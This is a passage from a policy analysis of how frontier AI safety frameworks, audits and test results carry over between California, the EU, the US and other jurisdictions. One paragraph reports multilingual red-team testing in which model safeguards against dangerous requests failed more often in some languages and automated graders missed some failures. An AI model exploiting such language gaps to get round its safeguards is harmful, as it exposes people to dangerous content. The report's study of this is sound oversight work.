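The frameworks had not converged by the 2025 assessment, when scores still ranged from 8% to 34%. Openness can also raise standards, because once a company has published a demanding rule, it is harder for others to call that rule impossible. Anthropic's description of its risk officer is an example, though few companies have followed it. A legal minimum would limit how far standards could fall, and companies could help by measuring risk against a fixed baseline instead of their competitors' latest releases. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021.

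Small developers are less able to afford audits than large ones. The computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone cost about $400,000, which is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 4% for one that earns $10 million. If customers come to expect an audit, large companies will find it easier to pay and may favour strict rules partly for that reason.

Free templates reduce the cost of writing a framework but not of auditing it. The state laws address this by exempting smaller developers from most duties, but a small company could still build a dangerous model. Regulators could instead base the depth of an audit on what the model can do, and use a shared fund to help small developers pay for it. A start-up with a modest model would then need only a few inexpensive tests, while one whose model could hack a power grid would face the same scrutiny as OpenAI.

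## Whether a framework and its audits carry over to other jurisdictions

Portability is how far other companies or jurisdictions can reuse a framework's text, the evidence of compliance with it, or an auditor's verdict. A developer that has paid for one audit would like regulators and customers everywhere to accept it. Governments have some reason to want this too, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and repeating an audit takes up their experts' time.

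Text is the easiest of these to carry over. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers British buyers the EU's quality management standard for AI, although the UK has left the EU. But similar words can mean different things in different jurisdictions. California and the EU both regulate the most powerful general-purpose models, but a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations meets only the EU's threshold. Both also call for reports of serious incidents, but only the EU's code, not California's law, covered the Hugging Face break-in.

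Regulators need a shared vocabulary and comparable tests to reuse evidence, such as a test result, from another jurisdiction. A foreign auditor's conclusion is harder to reuse because regulators usually don't see most of the evidence behind it, so they also have to trust the auditor and whoever supervises the auditor.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Companies in any country can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but the certificate does not give them a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act's article on quality management. Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office had indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, as adamleonsmith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on European standards. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286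 instead, which is the only standard that gives companies that presumption.

Part of the mismatch is whom the standards protect. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The AI Act instead protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The contrast isn't absolute, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect people. But a company could manage a risk to its own reputation well and still leave its customers exposed to harm.

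Auditors also check different things under the two standards. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286*, a webinar for BSI, that ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while EN 18286 covers whether each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The organisation's system for managing AI | The provider's quality system, with evidence for each AI system it covers |
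| Main concern | Responsible management of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Safeguards | The company selects from a list and justifies its choices | The company can't choose which of the Act's requirements to meet |
| Legal effect in the EU | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. It can keep much of its existing system, including its document controls, management roles, staff training and internal reviews. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap in these areas as high. The company must then add:

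- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will assess the software's conformity;
- requirements for this particular product, and tests it must pass at each stage of development;
- procedures for managing the data behind it;
- technical documentation, and instructions for the employers who use it;
- a plan for monitoring the software after sale;
- procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with the authorities;
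- ways to identify and address effects on applicants' fundamental rights.

BSI sells certification, so it benefits if certified companies think they need another assessment. But the European Commission, which doesn't sell certification, also says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality system the EU AI Act requires.

The company has until December 2027 to do this work, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software. It probably won't need a European auditor, because the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. Its ISO certificate falls short because it lacks evidence about the product, and having a more trusted auditor sign the same certificate wouldn't add that evidence.

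EN 18286 is also less useful outside the setting it was designed for. Naderi and colleagues checked which of its clauses a company with no high-risk systems could use. About 47% still worked fully and 37% needed reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so lost their purpose, because they depend on legal duties that such a company doesn't have.

### What a crosswalk can't show

Companies that follow one framework often use a crosswalk, a table that matches its clauses to those of another, to find out what else the other requires. Many crosswalks involve the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's collection of crosswalks includes one to ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published another for AI Verify, Singapore's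 testing framework, which combines questions about a company's procedures with software tests of its models.

Some provisions are easy to match. NIST's framework calls for clear, documented roles in managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on roles, responsibilities and authorities. A company could probably use the same organisation chart for both.

Other matches can be misleading. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, treat a match as partial if the two texts define a concept differently, or if one uses "shall" where the other uses "should". They split the duties of AI providers in a draft of the Act into 118 separate requirements so that people could compare them one by one. They describe NIST's crosswalks as less fine-grained, so a single row could hide several such differences.

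A crosswalk also can't provide a pass mark if neither framework has one. In its framework, NIST tells companies to evaluate fairness, and AI Verify includes tests for it, but NIST lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Two regulators who used the same test might reasonably require different scores. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a voice recognition system that misunderstands some accents, which may be tolerable in a primary school assessment but dangerous when someone is calling an ambulance.

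Combining crosswalks makes the problem worse. A company might use one crosswalk to map AI Verify to NIST's framework and another to map NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. If each match is partial, an AI Verify test may have little to do with the ISO clause it is eventually matched to. Even good crosswalks only compare documents, so a regulator can't use them to check whether the company did what either document requires.

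Openness helps here, because people can check a mapping between two texts only if they can read both. Hernandez and colleagues publish their mapping online so that others can inspect it, but say that reaching its full potential would require an agreement on access to harmonised standards without the current fees. The White House's framework for testing models is a more extreme case, because it is unpublished and nobody outside the process can compare its clauses with those of other frameworks. De Mooy (2026) was asking about its terms in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* two days after officials finished it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that Congress needs the text too, since legislators are trying to write their own rules for frontier models.

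### Testing one model in several countries

The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and their joint report shows how hard it can be to compare evidence. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45%, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of which it had developed privately. Of those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

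The o1 model did better than its predecessors on the American institute's hacking challenges but worse on the British institute's. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, because they used different challenges and conditions. But a regulator with a threshold of 40% would reach opposite conclusions depending on which result it received.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has tried to make such tests more comparable. It began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. (It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.) Its first trial tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it made up information that wasn't in a text it had been given.

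Singapore led the second exercise, in which the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards were less reliable in some languages than in others. The AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, more often in some languages than in others. A Kenyan regulator therefore can't assume that a model which refused dangerous requests in English will refuse them in Kiswahili, or that an automated grader will detect any failures to refuse.

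In 2025 the institutes ran a third exercise, testing AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They focused more on the testing methods than on the scores because people had little experience of testing agents. This was sensible, but the network has therefore produced better evidence so far about how to compare tests than about which models are safe.

The first two exercises were also easier to organise because anyone could download the models. Repeating them on an unreleased model would require the developer to give several governments access, including some that might want its capabilities for themselves.

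### Accepting a foreign verdict

A mutual recognition agreement lets one authority rely on test results or certificates from another country. In the type the EU commonly uses for products, the process works like this:

1. Two governments choose the products that the agreement will cover.
2. Each names testing bodies on its own territory that are competent to check products against the other side's rules.
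3. An exporter has its product tested at home, against the rules of the country where it wants to sell.
4. The importing country accepts the certificate without repeating the test.
5. Either government can challenge a testing body that it no longer trusts.

Two countries can accept each other's inspections without having identical rules. A factory in Ohio could follow American rules for the products it sells at home and have an American laboratory check its exports against European rules. But the governments need confidence in each other's inspectors, which can take a long time to develop. The EU and the US signed an agreement in 1998 that included inspections of drug factories, but American officials only began to rely on European inspections under it in 2017. They assessed each country's inspectorate before relying on it, and finished the last assessment in July 2019.

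Agreements also have to be updated when rules change. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU and Switzerland hadn't updated their agreement to cover them, and Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market. AI rules change much faster than those for medical devices. An auditor's verdict on Anthropic's framework in January 2026 would have had little bearing on the version that replaced it in February.

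The closest precedent for AI may be the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of IT products. About 30 countries have agreed to accept certificates from one another's approved schemes. Since 2014, they have generally had to do so only for the lower levels of assurance or for products tested against a jointly agreed specification, and they can make exceptions for national security. Governments could treat AI audits similarly, accepting a foreign audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, but insisting on their own auditor for anything that requires deeper trust.

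No known mutual recognition agreement covers audits of frontier AI. The AI Act would allow one for high-risk systems, since the EU can authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement. But an American body would need an American authority to vouch for it, and the White House accord creates no supervisor for auditors. California's register of AI auditors won't open until 2029. European officials who wanted to accept an audit under the accord would have to investigate the auditor themselves, which would remove much of the benefit of accepting it.

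Private arrangements allow some audits to carry over between countries. National accreditation bodies have agreed to treat one another's work on management-system certificates as equivalent, so a customer in Japan may accept a certificate issued in Germany. Regulators don't have to accept these certificates.

### One developer, three sets of demands

Suppose a company has signed both the White House accord and the EU code, and is about to release a model large enough to fall under California's law. In February it tests whether the exact version it plans to release can hack or help with biological weapons. The company also hires an auditor under the accord. It would like to send everyone the same file of evidence.

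| Item | What the company can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One core text for California and the EU's AI Office | A public version for California with justified redactions, and measurable levels of risk for the EU if the core text lacks them |
| Test results | The same logs and scores | A public summary for California, and a full argument for the EU that the remaining risk is acceptable |
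| Outside evaluation of the model | The EU evaluation, which the company can describe in its Californian report | Any tests that the evaluator's methods or access didn't cover |
| Audit under the accord | Its findings, as supporting evidence elsewhere | The EU's evaluation of the model, unless the auditor also did that work |
| Incident report | The timeline and technical findings | The decision on whether to report, the form and the deadline |

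The company can reuse most of the raw evidence if it ran the tests well enough to satisfy the strictest recipient, but it can reuse much less of the analysis. According to the California Legislature, the state's law requires the company to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards, so the company can mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in that explanation. But the AI Office couldn't tell from the certificate whether this model's risks are acceptable.

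The accord's audit is the hardest item to reuse because its auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, while the EU's external evaluator checks how dangerous the model is. If the company hires one firm for both jobs, it can save time by having the firm examine the logs once, but the company still needs a separate conclusion on each question.

Confidentiality rules restrict the authorities more than the company. The company can normally send its own test logs to regulators in both Sacramento and Brussels, but if it sends them only to Sacramento, regulators in Brussels may have trouble getting them. The section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces lets California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. It doesn't list foreign governments,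 and it doesn't cover the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

The AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an arrangement that adequately protects it. It isn't clear that a Californian agency could enter into one. Each authority may therefore hold part of the evidence about an incident and be unable to share it with the other.

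The company also faces limits on what it can share. If officials told it how the model scored on the government's classified cyber benchmark, it presumably couldn't repeat the score to the AI Office. A contract might prevent it from sharing an outside evaluator's test questions. Before the evaluation begins, the company could reduce this second problem by negotiating permission to share the full report with named regulators.

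### Complying with California through federal rules

SB 53 has its own small version of portability. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by following federal rules instead. In California, this works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements for reporting critical incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
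2. A developer declares that it intends to follow the federal document.
3. California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates California's law.
5. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

This arrangement applies a federal document's rules in California and keeps the state's power to punish developers, but the state may not receive evidence of violations. The document doesn't have to require reports to California, so a developer could report an incident only to the federal government. California's attorney general could still sue the developer for breaking the federal rules, but might need a federal agency's help to discover the violation.

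In California and New York, the provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to meet the state's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois also allows federal equivalents for its framework and annual audit requirements, so an audit under a future federal law could satisfy Illinois if the state judged that law strict enough.

The White House accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify in California, because its published commitments contain no comparable duty to report incidents. The government's testing framework might contain one, and the statute accepts guidance documents as well as laws. But California would have to compare the framework with state law and then hold developers to it, which is hard to do fairly when the public can't read it. Congress hasn't yet passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, so developers have little to choose from.

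Morrison Foerster points out that these provisions would also help the states if Congress legislates, because they reduce the conflict between state and federal duties and so weaken the argument that the federal law implicitly overrides the state ones. They wouldn't help against a federal law that explicitly overrode state rules.

### Why a jurisdiction might want different rules

Some differences between jurisdictions are deliberate. Governor Newsom of California contrasts the state's latest proposals with Washington's voluntary approach, which he compares to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Besides mandatory standards and oversight, California's advisers want the state to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. If California accepted compliance with the accord as sufficient, it would give up most of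 what makes these proposals different.

Experts also disagree about which rules work, and governments can learn from one another's attempts. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. Such evidence would be harder to get if every state had copied the same law, because nobody could compare the results of different rules. The Hugging Face break-in has already allowed one such comparison by exposing a gap in California's reporting rules that the EU's code doesn't have.

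Separate audits can catch more violations, too. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary developers, 700 follow their frameworks, and a strict auditor passes 95% of those and 30% of the rest. Suppose two countries each require a strict audit and the auditors make their mistakes independently. A developer that breaks its rules now has only a 9% chance of passing both (0.3 × 0.3). For a developer that does pass both, the probability that it complies is:

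$$\frac{700 \times 0.95^2}{700 \times 0.95^2 + 300 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.96$$

A pass from one strict audit would justify 88% confidence. If the countries instead agreed to accept each other's verdicts, and one of them had a lenient auditor, developers with something to hide would choose that auditor. In the worst case, where every developer did so, a pass would justify only 73% confidence.

The benefit of a second audit is probably smaller in practice, because auditors who use similar methods will often miss the same things. A second audit would also raise the share of compliant developers who fail at least one audit from 5% to about 10%, and the second team would be unavailable for other work. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act alone, and a start-up that had to spend as much in several countries might stay out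 of some of them.

Many of the differences between jurisdictions are also administrative, rather than matters of values or policy experiments. For example, a company may have to put the same timeline on three different forms, which teaches governments little. Regulators could agree on common definitions, file formats and rules for recording how a test was run, and still set their own thresholds. The EU and California could then examine the same hacking test and logs but reach different decisions about whether the company may release the model.
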